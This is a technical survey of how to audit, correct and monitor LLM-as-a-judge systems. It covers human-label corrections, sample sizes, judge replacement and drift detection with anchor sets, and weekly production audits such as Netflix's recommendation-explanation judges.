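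That advantage depends on the judge's error rates staying the same, and they often don't. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, cite an earlier analysis of three judges that assessed whether AI agents had completed web tasks. The judges' sensitivity was 84% to 88% for the shortest third of the agents' records, but 18% to 48% for the longest third. They caution that length alone may not explain the drop.

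They also derive the size of the resulting error:

Error = [true rate × (new sensitivity − old sensitivity) + (1 − true rate) × (old specificity − new specificity)] / (old sensitivity + old specificity − 1)

If the specificity in the worked audit fell from 57% to 40% and nothing else changed, the corrected rate would be about 6.6 points too high. When the judge is barely better than guessing, the denominator is small, so dividing by it magnifies every error.

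*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an extreme example of a correction reversing the ranking of two models. On biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but a correction that used the same error rates for both models put Gemma 33 points behind (95% interval 19 to 49). The judge's sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.38 for Qwen's answers but only 1.09 for Gemma's, and a sum of 1 is no better than guessing. PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at 15 points.

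Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each system, with intervals, and making weaker claims if either rate is low or differs between systems. Taking a new random audit from the answers being scored is safer still. Ameur and colleagues compared four agents in a partly simulated study. Reusing one pair of error rates produced errors of up to 24.5 points and never ranked the agents correctly in 250 runs. With random audits, the average error for each agent stayed below 0.3 points.

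Even a fresh audit can mislead if the auditors choose claims because they look interesting or are easy to check. The auditors have to sample claims at random within each verdict, and the raters should not see the judge's labels.

The raters need to be reliable too, because the correction treats every disagreement as the judge's mistake. If the raters had overlooked a supporting line for three of the ten accepted claims they marked "unsupported", the corrected rate would be 82.9% instead of 80.4%. Having a second person check the disagreements and a sample of the agreements would catch some of these errors.

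Claims from the same answer often share a source, so a judge may get several wrong for the same reason. The worked audit's margin is calculated as if every claim were independent, so it would be too narrow if many sampled claims came from the same few answers. Auditors can avoid this by sampling one claim per answer, with weights to account for answers of different lengths, or by calculating the interval from whole answers.

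### How many claims to label

The number of labels needed depends mainly on the margin of error. These figures use the error rates from the worked audit and assume a very large set of judged claims:

| 95% margin | Random sample, judge ignored | Equal numbers of accepted and rejected claims | Best split by verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±5 points | 240 | 210 | 160 |
| ±3 points | 670 | 590 | 450 |
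| ±2 points | 1,510 | 1,320 | 1,020 |

The best split puts about 78% of the labels on accepted claims and 22% on rejected ones. Accepted claims get more labels because there are many more of them, even though their verdicts are more often right. Sampling in proportion to group size (84% and 16%) is almost as good and needs no pilot. Choi and colleagues saw a larger benefit from proportional sampling when they grouped GPT-5.5's answers by the model's stated confidence, because the groups were very unequal in size. With 200 labels, the typical error was 4.6 points with equal numbers per group and 2.5 points with proportional numbers.

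Labeling equal numbers of accepted and rejected claims may still be the better choice if the team also wants to know why the judge rejects sound claims. If catching unsupported claims matters most, the team needs to label far more accepted claims than the overall score requires. In the worked audit, 200 labels gave a margin of error of 5 points for the score and about 15 for specificity, the share of unsupported claims that the judge rejects.

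The example from Lee and colleagues, in which about 200 labels are enough for an interval less than 10 points wide, is too optimistic as a general guide. Its raw rate is 30%, which for their judge means that none of the answers is right, and the interval is cut off at zero. At a raw rate of 84%, the same formula gives an interval about 18 points wide with 200 labels split equally.

Auditors should decide how many labels to collect before they start. If they keep checking the interval and stop when they like the result, an ordinary 95% interval will miss the true rate more than 5% of the time.

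### Claims on which experts disagree

The corrections so far assume that each claim has one right label, but some claims don't. In the bridge passage, for example, the bridge closed "after cracks were found", and careful readers could disagree about whether the cracks were the cause. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* that judges are usually tested against a single label per item, even when the criteria allow more than one reasonable reading.

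When raters disagree, they should first discuss whether they read the passage differently or applied the rubric differently. If one of them missed a sentence, they can correct the mistake. If the rubric is unclear, its owners can add a rule and the raters can relabel the affected claims.

If raters still disagree about a claim, auditors can record the share who accept it, so a claim accepted by three of five raters would count as 0.6. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) takes this approach with sentence pairs that were each labelled by 100 people, comparing judges with the full spread of human answers. Prediction-powered inference can use these fractions directly. The corrected score then estimates how often a typical rater would accept a claim, which is a reasonable target if the raters resemble the people who will read the answers.

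Another option is to calculate the score twice, counting the disputed claims first as unsupported and then as supported. Suppose the worked audit had these labels:

| | Clearly supported | Disputed | Clearly unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 accepted claims | 86 | 8 | 6 |
| 100 rejected claims | 20 | 20 | 60 |

Lowest rate = 0.84 × 0.86 + 0.16 × 0.20 ≈ 75.4%

Highest rate = 0.84 × 0.94 + 0.16 × 0.40 ≈ 85.4%

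Counting each disputed claim as half supported gives 80.4%, the same as before. The range is about as wide as the 95% interval from the original audit. Labelling more claims would narrow the interval, but the range would stay about the same until someone decided what the rubric should count as support.

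## What happens when the judge model is replaced

An audit measures the errors of one judge, so the correction based on it no longer applies once the model or prompt changes. Teams change judges to save money or get better verdicts, and sometimes because a company retires the model. The score can then change even if the answers are the same.

### Larger and newer judges

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) kept the answers fixed and changed only the judge. It tested four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of a hosted model, from MiniMax M2 to M2.7. In three of the datasets, the judge chose the better of two answers. In the fourth, from Han and colleagues, it graded single answers on three levels.

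In 18 comparisons between a judge and the next one in its series, about one difference would look significant by chance at the usual 5% level. After a correction for this, only the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters was a clear improvement, and only on two datasets. On LLMBar, which contains examples designed to mislead judges, that step raised accuracy from 46.3% to 61.7%. No MiniMax release differed from the one before it by more than 2.2 points.

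Even the smallest and largest Qwen3 judges did not always differ in the expected direction:

| Dataset | Accuracy, 1.7 billion parameters | Accuracy, 32 billion |
|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | 46.3% | 67.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | 62.5% | 68.8% |
| PandaLM | 77.9% | 76.9% |
| Judge's Verdict | 59.5% | 53.0% |

The drops in the last two rows could be due to chance. Still, the Judge's Verdict task is the closest of the four to checking whether a passage supports a claim, and the larger model shows no sign of an advantage on it.

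Replacing a judge can also change many verdicts while barely changing the overall score. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026), two judges checked the same 9,226 cited claims and found 51% and 52% of them supported. They agreed on only 74.9% of the verdicts (kappa 0.50), so swapping one judge for the other would change about 2,300 verdicts.

### How far scores move between versions

Zhang and Yang tested whether a newer judge is stricter, using 348 research proposals derived from machine-learning conference submissions. The old and new versions of each judge scored the same texts with the same prompt. The researchers fixed the exact weights for three pairs of open models and later added two pairs of hosted models.

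The table gives the average shift in scores in standard deviations, a measure of how widely the scores were spread. The anchors were 48 proposals, some clearly sound, some clearly flawed and the rest ordinary. The wider set contained 220 other proposals, or 300 for Mistral.

| Replacement | Shift on the anchors | Shift on the wider set |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient |
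| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter (could be chance) |
| Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient | 0.45 more lenient |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | 0.45 stricter | 0.73 stricter |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash to V4 Pro | 0.42 more lenient | Not tested |

Three of the five new judges were more lenient, so a team can't tell from a judge's release date whether it will be stricter or more lenient. The team can't rely on the average score either. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals (by 0.80 standard deviations) and more lenient on strong ones (by 0.43), and these shifts largely cancelled out in the average. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of proposals the same score, so a team can learn little about its judgment from its average.

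The Mistral failure also depended on the prompt. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning cut the share of anchors with the most common score from about 90% to between 50% and 73%, but changed the old version's spread of scores much less. On a separate set of code reviews, Mistral-Small 3.2 worked normally, and the two Qwen versions barely differed. A replacement may therefore be safe for one kind of text but not for another.

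Switching the judge from Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 changed 37% of the proposals in the top 30%, but some of those changes would have happened without a replacement. Running the same version twice changed 24% for Qwen 3.5 and 29% for Qwen 3.6, so the new version accounts for only about 10 to 12 points. Anyone comparing two judges needs to run each of them more than once to distinguish the effect of the new version from ordinary randomness.

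Giving both versions of the judge the same factual notes about a proposal did little to bring their scores closer together. This is relevant to support checking, where both judges always read the same source. The evidence is only indirect, though, because the notes deliberately left out anything evaluative and covered about 5% of the flaws that human reviewers had identified. A source passage, by contrast, should contain most of what a support judge needs.

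The written reasons are more informative. Another language model compared the two versions' reasons for proposals whose score had moved by at least a point. For Qwen, 46% of these pairs gave the same assessment but a different score, compared with 19% for Gemma and 16% for Mistral, whose versions had usually assessed the proposals differently. A team can make a similar check if its support judge copies a span for each verdict. When the old and new judges copy the same words but disagree, they probably differ in strictness. If they copy different spans, one of them may have missed something.

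### Converting old scores to new ones

Zhang and Yang propose testing a new judge on anchors before using it, which takes about 200 model calls. The response depends on the result:

| What has changed | How to recognise it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The judge no longer separates good items from bad ones | More than half the scores are identical, or sound and flawed items score almost the same | Don't use the new judge |
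| The ranking of items | The versions agree with each other less than either agrees with itself on a repeat run | Rescore old items with the new judge, or keep the old judge |
| Only the general level of scores | The versions disagree on more than 10% of accept-or-reject decisions, but neither problem above is present | Calibrate |

To calibrate, a team uses the anchor scores to fit a curve that estimates the new judge's scores from the old ones. For the two GPT versions, this cut disagreement over which proposals to accept from 32.7% to 19.1% in the wider set. For Gemma, every curve the researchers tried predicted the new scores less well than the unconverted old scores did. A curve gives the same estimate to all proposals with the same old score, so it couldn't account for the new judge being stricter on some of them and more lenient on others.

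This kind of calibration can't convert individual verdicts from a support judge that only accepts or rejects claims. Suppose the old judge accepted 800 claims and the new one would reject 100 of them. All 800 have the same old verdict, so no conversion rule can pick out the 100. A team can correct the total using human labels, but it has to run the new judge on the old claims to get comparable verdicts for each one.

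### A replacement that changed a support score

A small study shows how much a support score can depend on the judge. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) gave two models three-part questions, with reference material that often covered only one or two of the parts. A judge then checked each part of the answer for claims that went beyond the material. An answer could reword the material, but dropping "most" or changing "may" to "will" counted as an unsupported addition.

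Claude Haiku 4.5 judged all the answers first, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 then judged the same ones. These are the results for answers written without an instruction to keep to the material:

| Measure | Model that wrote the answers | Haiku 4.5 as judge | Sonnet 5.5 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered parts with an unsupported addition | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25% | 56% |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 26% | 41% |
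| All parts handled correctly | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54% | 30% |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 32% |

With Haiku as the judge, Haiku's own answers scored 10 points higher than Llama's on parts handled correctly (95% interval 1 to 19). When Sonnet replaced it as the judge, Haiku's answers scored 2 points lower than Llama's, with an interval from 11 points lower to 8 points higher. The swap would have changed the conclusion of anyone choosing between Haiku and Llama.

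Haiku judged both models' answers more leniently than Sonnet did, and the larger change for Haiku's own answers may reflect self-preference. Mohammadi points out that the two models write differently, which could also explain the larger change, and the data cannot separate the two explanations. It is also unclear which judge was more accurate. On 30 parts that Mohammadi labelled without seeing the verdicts, Haiku matched the labels on 20 and Sonnet on 22. The study has only 30 cases, and Mohammadi, the only labeller, also wrote the rubric.

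The hand checks show the risk of changing a rubric more clearly. High agreement between Mohammadi and the judge under the old rubric was no evidence that the judge could apply the new one. The old rubric had no separate verdict for unsupported additions, and the two agreed on 28 of 30 parts. After Mohammadi added that verdict, they agreed on 18 of 30 in a new sample. Five of the twelve disagreements were Mohammadi's own mistakes, so the finer distinction was hard for the person as well.

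*PromptOps* (2026) points out that even a prompt edit that fixes known errors can cause new ones in cases the judge used to handle well. An edited prompt therefore needs the same tests as a new model.

### Anchors and accumulating evidence

Some replacements happen without notice, as when a company updates a hosted model or a colleague edits a prompt. If the score then falls, the team cannot tell from the score alone whether the answers have become worse or the judge has become stricter.

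*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates these explanations with an anchor set, a collection of items and human labels that never change. At regular intervals, the current judge scores a randomly chosen anchor. New answers cannot affect the anchors, so a lasting shift in the anchors' scores must come from the judge.

The method first measures the gap between the judge and the human label, with both on a scale from 0 to 1:

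Rescaled gap = (judge's score − human label + 1) / 2

A rescaled gap of 0.5 means the judge's score matches the reference score, and a higher value means the judge was more generous. The baseline is the original judge's average rescaled gap over the whole anchor set, so a judge that was always slightly lenient won't trigger an alarm just by staying that way.

The next step works like gambling. Imagine two gamblers who each start with one unit of money. One bets that the judge has become more lenient, and the other bets that it has become stricter. After each anchor, the first gambler's money is multiplied by:

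1 + bet × (rescaled gap − baseline)

The difference in brackets has the opposite sign for the second gambler. If the judge has not changed, the gap equals the baseline on average and neither gambler can expect to gain. If the judge has changed, one gambler tends to get richer, and that gambler's money measures the evidence against the hypothesis of no change.

Each gambler must choose a bet size before seeing the next result. The bet is also capped so that the worst possible result can leave a gambler with nothing but never in debt. For the gambler betting on leniency, the cap is 1 divided by the baseline.

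The alarm sounds when either gambler's money reaches a threshold:

Threshold = 2 × number of rubrics / false-alarm limit

A "rubric" here is one quality that the judge scores, such as accuracy. With one rubric and a 5% limit on false alarms, the threshold is 2 / 0.05 = 40. The numerator is 2 because each rubric has two gamblers.

### A toy run

Suppose the baseline is 0.50, and after a change of judge every anchor has a rescaled gap of 0.55. The judge is now scoring each anchor 0.10 above its human label. With a bet of 1, each anchor multiplies the evidence by 1 + 1 × (0.55 − 0.50) = 1.05:

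| Anchors scored since the change | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 1.6 |
| 50 | 11.5 |
| 75 | 38.8 |
| 76 | 40.8 (alarm) |

The bet in this example is capped at 1 / 0.50 = 2. A bet of 2 would increase the evidence by 10% per anchor and trigger the alarm earlier, at the 39th anchor. However, a single anchor that the judge scored 0 and the human scored 1 would then reduce the evidence to zero permanently. Li's rule sets the bet from the size and variability of earlier gaps, so it bets less when those gaps are erratic.

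Yes-or-no support verdicts would vary more than this. The rescaled gap is 0.5 when the judge agrees with the human, 1 when it wrongly accepts a claim and 0 when it wrongly rejects one. With a bet of 1, these gaps multiply the evidence by 1, 1.5 and 0.5 respectively. If the changed judge wrongly accepts 15% of the anchors and wrongly rejects 5%, the average gap is still 0.55, but the alarm will typically take about 140 anchors to go off instead of 76.

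### Why repeated testing causes false alarms

A more familiar method, the rolling z-test, compares the average gap over a window of recent anchors with the baseline and repeats the significance test whenever a new result arrives. A single test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm. Over 27 independent tests, the chance of at least one would be 75% (1 − 0.95²⁷). Successive windows share most of their anchors, so the chance rises more slowly than that, but it keeps rising as long as monitoring continues.

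The betting method lets a team check the evidence after every anchor while keeping the overall chance of a false alarm to at most 5%. When the judge hasn't changed, the game is fair, so the average wealth of many gamblers stays at 1 unit however long they play. If more than one in 40 of them reached 40 units and stopped there, the average would be above 1. Each gambler therefore has at most a 1 in 40 chance of ever causing a false alarm, and the two together have at most a 5% chance.

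### Blaming the judge or the answers

Li also monitors the answers, using a cheap judge to score all of them, the main judge to score a sample, and a similar bet to accumulate evidence that quality has fallen on some topic. A stricter main judge can set off this alarm even if the answers are as good as before, possibly before the anchors show that the judge has changed.

The method therefore includes a waiting period after the answer alarm, called a guard window. If the anchor alarm sounds before the answer alarm or during the window, the verdict is that the judge changed. If the window ends without an anchor alarm, the verdict is that the answers got worse.

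In the toy run, suppose the judge scores one anchor for every five answers, so the 76th anchor comes 380 answers after the change. If the answer alarm sounds after 200 answers, a window of 50 closes at answer 250, before that anchor is scored, and the rule wrongly attributes the alarm to the answers. A window of 300 stays open until answer 500, so the rule correctly attributes the alarm to the judge. However, a longer window makes the team wait longer before acting on a real decline in quality.

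### Results on two real changes

Li simulated streams of 1,200 items from two datasets, HelpSteer2 and TL;DR. HelpSteer2 contains chatbot responses that people had rated for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness, and TL;DR contains summaries with human ratings. The judge changed at the 300th item. Each stream used 200 anchors, with one scored for every five items, and the false-alarm limit was 10%.

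In one test, Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro. Li calls this a silent version update, though moving from Pro to Flash also changes the model tier. In the other test, the model stayed the same but received a stricter prompt that included the advice "when torn, choose the lower". Zhang and colleagues used a similar tie-break rule in the clinical study.

| Result | HelpSteer2 | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
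| New model, correctly attributed to the judge | 60 of 60 runs | 50 of 60 |
| Stricter prompt, attributed to the judge with a guard window of 50 | 91 of 120 | 115 of 120 |
| Stricter prompt, attributed to the judge with a guard window of 300 | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
| Unchanged streams with a false anchor alarm | 2 of 60 | 2 of 60 |
| Unchanged streams with a false alarm from the rolling z-test | 75% | 67% |

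The result of 60 out of 60 is less impressive than it looks. The new model was more lenient on average, and the answer monitor detects only falling scores, so the change was unlikely to be mistaken for a decline in the answers. Two of the 60 alarms also seem to have been false alarms from before the change, since the anchor test detected only 97% of these changes in Li's comparison with other methods.

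The stricter prompt is a better test because it lowered most scores and did set off the answer alarm. In half of the 120 runs, however, the answers had also become worse. The rule is designed to attribute the alarm to the judge in such cases, because a changed judge can't reliably measure the answers. A team that stopped investigating at that point would miss a real decline in the answers.

These results also required many anchors. With 50 anchors, scored at a rate of one for every 20 items, the test detected the new model in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset. With all 200, scored at a rate of one for every five items, the median delay before detection on HelpSteer2 was 498 items (about 100 anchors) for the new model and 370 items (about 74 anchors) for the stricter prompt. The method is too slow to catch a change on the first day unless the team scores anchors quickly. Scoring them at the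 faster rate cost about a fifth as much as having the main judge score every item.

Page-Hinkley, a traditional change detector, avoided most false alarms after Li calibrated it on unchanged streams. But it detected the new model in only 8% of the HelpSteer2 runs and 40% of the TL;DR runs, so the betting method was better at finding small changes.

Li did not test the method on source support. The closest rating tested is probably summary accuracy, which shifted less than the other three TL;DR ratings under both changes. Judgments about facts may therefore be more stable, in which case the alarm would take longer to go off. But Mohammadi's results suggest that support scores can also shift a lot. The limit on false alarms should still apply to support verdicts, because it holds for any scores within a fixed range, but the speed of detection has to be measured again.

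### What anchors miss

The anchor alarm shows that the judge has changed, but not that it has become worse. The human labels are the same before and after, so they cancel out when the method compares the average gap with the baseline. A new judge that corrects the old one's leniency can also cause an alarm. To find out which judge is better, the team has to compare how often each matches the labels.

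Changes in opposite directions can also cancel out. When Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro, the average correctness score on HelpSteer2 moved by only 0.008, although 30% of the individual scores changed. Similarly, a new support judge could accept more unsupported claims while rejecting more supported ones. Testing supported and unsupported anchors separately would detect this, but it would double the number of gamblers and so raise the threshold for a 5% limit from 40 to 80.

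A change that affects only one type of claim is hard to see in an average. If a new judge's acceptance rate is 30 percentage points higher for claims with numbers, and those claims make up a tenth of the anchors, the overall acceptance rate rises by only 3 points and the rescaled gap by 0.015. Even if every anchor showed that gap, a bet of 1 would need 248 anchors to reach 40. Li tested all topics together because separate tests would each have fewer anchors and a higher threshold.

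Anchors also provide no evidence about kinds of claim they don't include. If an assistant starts citing tables or combining two sources in one sentence, anchors made from single paragraphs cannot show how a new judge handles those claims. Anchors can mislead even when the texts are similar. In Zhang and Yang's results, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 disagreed about whether to accept 12.5% of the anchors but 32.7% of the wider set. When new kinds of claim appear, a team should add anchors for them and calculate a new baseline, but keep reporting the original anchors separately to allow comparison over time.

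If the judge stays the same but becomes less accurate because the answers it checks have changed, its results on the anchors won't show the drop, and only fresh human labels can reveal it. The anchors' frozen labels can also become outdated if the team changes its definition of support.

### Replacing a judge step by step

*DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a test of AI research tools, had to replace its judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, because Google was retiring the model in June 2026. The team announced the change in April. It compared three candidates against human ratings of 200 reports and chose GPT-5.5, which had the highest combined score for agreement with people (71.8, against 70.6 and 70.1 for the other two). Until the end of May, the team accepted results from either the old or the new judge and kept a separate leaderboard for each. It also planned to rescore the original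 paper's results.

This replacement was careful but left two gaps. The benchmark's citation checker also changed, to GPT-5.4 mini, but the *DeepResearch Bench* announcement gives a human comparison only for the judge of report quality. On the same day, the team released a new way of cleaning up long articles before judging them, so a change in a tool's score could come from either the new judge or the new cleaning method.

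A team should first use a dated model version where one exists and save everything else that can affect a verdict: the prompt, the settings, the claims, the source text and the code that reads the judge's output. The code matters because a new judge may format its verdicts differently. Yang and colleagues recommend reporting how many outputs the code could read and what happened to the rest. In one of their experiments, in which judges debated each other, the code treated unreadable first-round verdicts as votes for answer A. It kept no count of them, so the researchers could not tell how much of an apparent gain of up to 32 points came from the debate.

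Pinning the judge's version reduces the risk of an unannounced change but may not remove it. In some of Mohammadi's early runs, with randomness set to zero, one case got the same verdicts in nine of ten runs on one day and the opposite result in all three runs six days later, so regular anchor checks are still worthwhile for a hosted judge with a fixed version number.

While the old judge is still available, the team should run both judges on the same stored claims and compare them claim by claim. In this invented example, 1,000 claims go to each judge:

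| | New judge accepts | New judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Old judge accepts** | 760 | 80 | 840 |
| **Old judge rejects** | 50 | 110 | 160 |
| **Total** | 810 | 190 | 1,000 |

Suppose two judges check the same 1,000 claims, and the new judge rejects 80 that the old one accepted and accepts 50 that the old one rejected. The share of claims accepted falls from 84% to 81%, but 130 verdicts have changed. Human raters should label those 130 claims without knowing which judge gave which verdict. If they agree with the new judge on 60 of the 80 and 30 of the 50, the new judge is right about 90 of the changed claims and the old one about 40. The new judge is therefore 5 percentage points more accurate on the full 1,000.

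The other 870 claims cannot affect that comparison, but raters should still label a sample of them to find errors that the two judges share.

Next, both judges should score the whole anchor set several times. A planned replacement doesn't need the betting method, since the team knows when the change will happen and can score every anchor at once. The team should compare sensitivity and specificity separately, both overall and for each important type of claim, and check whether the differences are larger than those between repeat runs of the same judge. If the new judge does worse, rewording the prompt may help, but the new prompt must go through the same tests.

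Once the new judge is in use, its average score on the anchors becomes the baseline, and the evidence for a further change resets to 1. Correcting the new judge's scores also requires a new audit.

Finally, the team should restate its past scores to match the new judge. Suppose the new judge accepts 78% of the claims in next month's answers. A chart that mixed the two judges would show a drop from 84% to 78%, but half of that drop would come from the replacement, because the new judge would have accepted only 81% of the claims in the old answers.

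The safest way to restate an old score is to run the new judge on all the old claims. If that costs too much, the team can rescore a random sample and apply the average difference, with its margin of error. In the example, a sample of 1,000 claims gives a difference of 3 points, plus or minus about 2.2, and narrowing the margin to 1 point would take about 5,000 claims. The effect of changing judges depends on the claims, so the team would have to repeat the estimate for periods when the answers were very different. If the team no longer has the old answers or the source text, it should keep the two sets of scores separate and mark the date of the change.

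## Weekly audits of a judge in production

A judge can start to agree with people less often, even if its model and prompt never change, because the answers it checks have changed. Suppose a judge is right about 95% of claims that restate a sentence from the source, but only 70% of claims that require a calculation, such as "sales rose by a third" when the source gives two annual totals. If calculations make up 10% of the claims, the judge is right 92.5% of the time. If the assistant starts answering questions about company accounts and calculations rise to 40% of the claims, the judge is right only 85% of the time.

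Raters can also change their standard. The bridge passage says that the bridge closed to lorries "after cracks were found". Raters might at first accept a claim that it closed because of cracks. After seeing many answers that present a sequence of events as cause and effect, they might start marking such claims as partially supported. Their agreement with the judge would then fall, even though the judge, the claims and the passages had not changed.

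### Recommendation explanations at Netflix

*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Netflix compared its judges' verdicts with people's every week. The Netflix app can show a short message linking a recommended title to something the member has already watched, for example by comparing a holiday romance to *My Secret Santa*. In the company's experiments, a language model wrote hundreds of thousands of these messages a week.

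Three judges each checked one condition that a message had to meet. Each judge read the message and some catalogue information about the titles, then returned "pass" or "fail" with a reason. Netflix keeps the exact conditions confidential, but Kong and colleagues say that messages must be accurate, specific to the title and free of offensive content. The task therefore only partly overlaps with checking claims against source passages.

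If a message failed, the model that wrote it received the judge's reason and could revise it up to three times. The system dropped any message that still failed. More than 75% of messages passed.

A wrong reason could spoil a revision even when the verdict was right, so the team tuned the judges' rubrics on reasons as well as verdicts. It used about 900 messages labelled by people, who had explained every "fail". Another language model compared the judge's reasons with the human ones, and the tuning process treated a mismatch as an error. On two of the three conditions, this raised the share of bad messages caught more than tuning on verdicts alone did. On the third, the judge already caught nearly all the bad messages with the original rubric.

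Once the judges were in use, people labelled a sample of about 300 messages a week. The team drew it from three groups: messages that passed at once, messages that passed after revision, and messages that the system dropped. It kept the proportions the same each week so that the results would be comparable, and included extra messages about new titles, where it expected problems to appear first. (Such a sample needs weights before it can give an error rate for the whole service.)

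At least three people labelled each message, and the majority label counted as correct. The team then scored the judge and each rater against the majority on three measures: the share of bad messages rejected, the share of good messages passed, and the share of bad messages rejected for the right reason. The judge had to reach this score on each measure:

Lowest acceptable score = raters' average score − 2 × standard deviation of the raters' scores

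The limit is therefore lower when the raters disagree more. Kong and colleagues chose this rule over a fixed threshold so that the judge would not fail just because a week's messages were hard for everyone to score. They applied it to the whole sample and separately to new titles. A score below the limit would trigger another round of rubric tuning, and a person would review the new rubric before it went live.

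The judge stayed within the limits on every measure throughout a five-week online test with tens of millions of members. This is encouraging, but five weeks gives only about five weekly samples, and Kong and colleagues report neither the judge's scores nor the limits. Because the audits never triggered an alarm, the test also couldn't show whether they would catch a real decline.

People reading the messages found problems that the agreement figures did not show. Some verdicts depended on how confidently the message was worded. Comparisons between stand-up comedy specials could go wrong because two shows shared catalogue tags but came from very different cultures. Other messages met all three conditions but were still confusing. Agreement figures can't expose gaps in the rubric, because a judge and a rater who both follow it will pass a confusing message if it has no rule against one.

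### When noisy raters lower the bar

A limit based on human disagreement can let a poor judge pass. In this invented example, three raters label every message in the sample. A message counts as bad if at least two of them reject it, and each rater's score is the share of bad messages they rejected.

| Raters | Individual scores | Average | Standard deviation | Lowest acceptable score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
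| All careful | 96%, 94%, 92% | 94% | 2 points | 90% |
| All equally unsure | 80%, 80%, 80% | 80% | 0 points | 80% |
| One careless | 96%, 94%, 62% | 84% | 19 points | 46% |

A judge that missed half the bad messages would fail the audit in the first two cases but pass in the third, so one careless rater is enough to make the audit almost useless.

The second row also shows that the rule doesn't quite work as intended. Kong and colleagues expect harder messages to increase the standard deviation. But if the raters all find them equally hard, their scores may be similar, and the limit falls only because their average is lower. The standard deviation grows when some raters depart from the majority more than others, which may be a sign of poor training.

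The rule also puts the judge at a disadvantage because each rater helps decide the majority label and the judge doesn't. If three raters labelled messages by tossing coins, each would match the majority 75% of the time, while a judge doing the same would match it only 50% of the time. Comparing each rater with the majority of the other raters would remove this advantage, but would need at least four raters to avoid ties.

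A team using such a rule should also set a fixed minimum that the judge must reach however much the raters disagree. If the limit suddenly drops, the team should check the raters before it accepts the judge's result. It can include some messages with well-established labels in the sample to see whether a particular rater has become careless.

### Rewriting the judge's prompt as the stream changes

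The Netflix judge never needed retuning during the test, so the results are little evidence of how well retuning works. *PromptOps* tests retuning by deliberately changing the stream of items while keeping the judge's model fixed. The items were replies from shopping chatbots that people had rated from 1 to 5 for qualities such as bias and toxicity. This task differs from checking claims against sources, but keeping the prompt up to date is a similar problem.

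Each run had 500 items, and the mix of high and low human scores changed abruptly after item 214. The system updated the judge's prompt at items 20, 50, 95, 163, 265 and 417, using the human scores for the items processed so far. The researchers compared rewriting only the rubric, revising the whole prompt, adding rules and worked examples, and searching for the best set of examples to include. Some runs combined two or more of these methods.

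The table shows how much lower the judge's average error was with the updated prompt than with the original. A negative figure means the updated prompt did worse. The figures are medians for one of the three kinds of change the researchers tested.

| Judge | Method | Just before the change | Just after | After the next update | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | Rewrite the rubric | 58% | −12% | 11% | 25% |
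| GPT-5.4-nano | Revise the prompt, then choose examples | 51% | 21% | 26% | 27% |
| Gemma 4 | Rewrite the rubric | 59% | −11% | 16% | 39% |
| Gemma 4 | Add rules and examples | 59% | 31% | 46% | 51% |
| Gemma 4 | Choose examples | 40% | 40% | 34% | 32% |

After each of the three kinds of change, all 12 combinations of judge and method chosen for this test initially lost some of their advantage over the original prompt. By the end, all 12 were again more accurate than the original prompt, but most had not regained their earlier advantage. The rewritten rubrics were among the best before the change and the worst just after it, which suggests they had been fitted too closely to the earlier items. A support judge could have the same problem if a team tuned it while nearly all claims were supported. It might learn to accept doubtful claims, then miss many errors when the answers got worse.

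An update can also increase a judge's error. After a different kind of change in the answers, rewriting the rubric for GPT-5.4-nano left the judge with about twice the error of the original prompt, even after the next update. The choice of data may partly explain this. At item 265, the system drew its lessons from items 164 to 265, half of which came before the change. It then chose between candidate prompts using items 96 to 163, all from before the change. A team that knows when its answers changed should test a new prompt on items from both before and after the change.

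The best method depended on the judge. In an initial comparison without a sudden change, only two of 23 set-ups were accurate for both models without using too many tokens (pieces of text a model reads or writes), and those two rewrote the rubric. Adding rules and examples worked best for Gemma 4 but used about 18.7 million tokens per run, or roughly 37,000 per item judged. A larger version of this method used 26.3 million without doing better. With only three runs per set-up, small differences between methods could be due to chance.

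The average error fell from 0.59 to 0.49 points for one method and from 0.53 to 0.47 for another when the system updated the prompt whenever recent errors were too high, instead of on a fixed schedule. These were the best results, and they came from the setting that reacted fastest and so ran the most updates.

The experiment also assumed that a reliable human score arrived immediately for every item. At Netflix's rate of 300 labels a week, 500 scores would take almost two weeks to collect and would cover only a tiny fraction of the messages. Prompt updates would therefore probably be slower and less reliable in production than in the experiment.

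### People revise their criteria while grading

Both Netflix and *PromptOps* treat human labels as the standard the judge has to meet. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) found in *Who Validates the Validators?* that this standard can change while people are grading, and called this "criteria drift".

Nine experienced developers used a tool that turned their grades into automatic checks. Most worked on a prompt for extracting the names of people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets. Some added criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and some reinterpreted existing criteria. Two developers initially rejected any output containing an entity that wasn't a proper noun. After seeing how often this happened, they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns.

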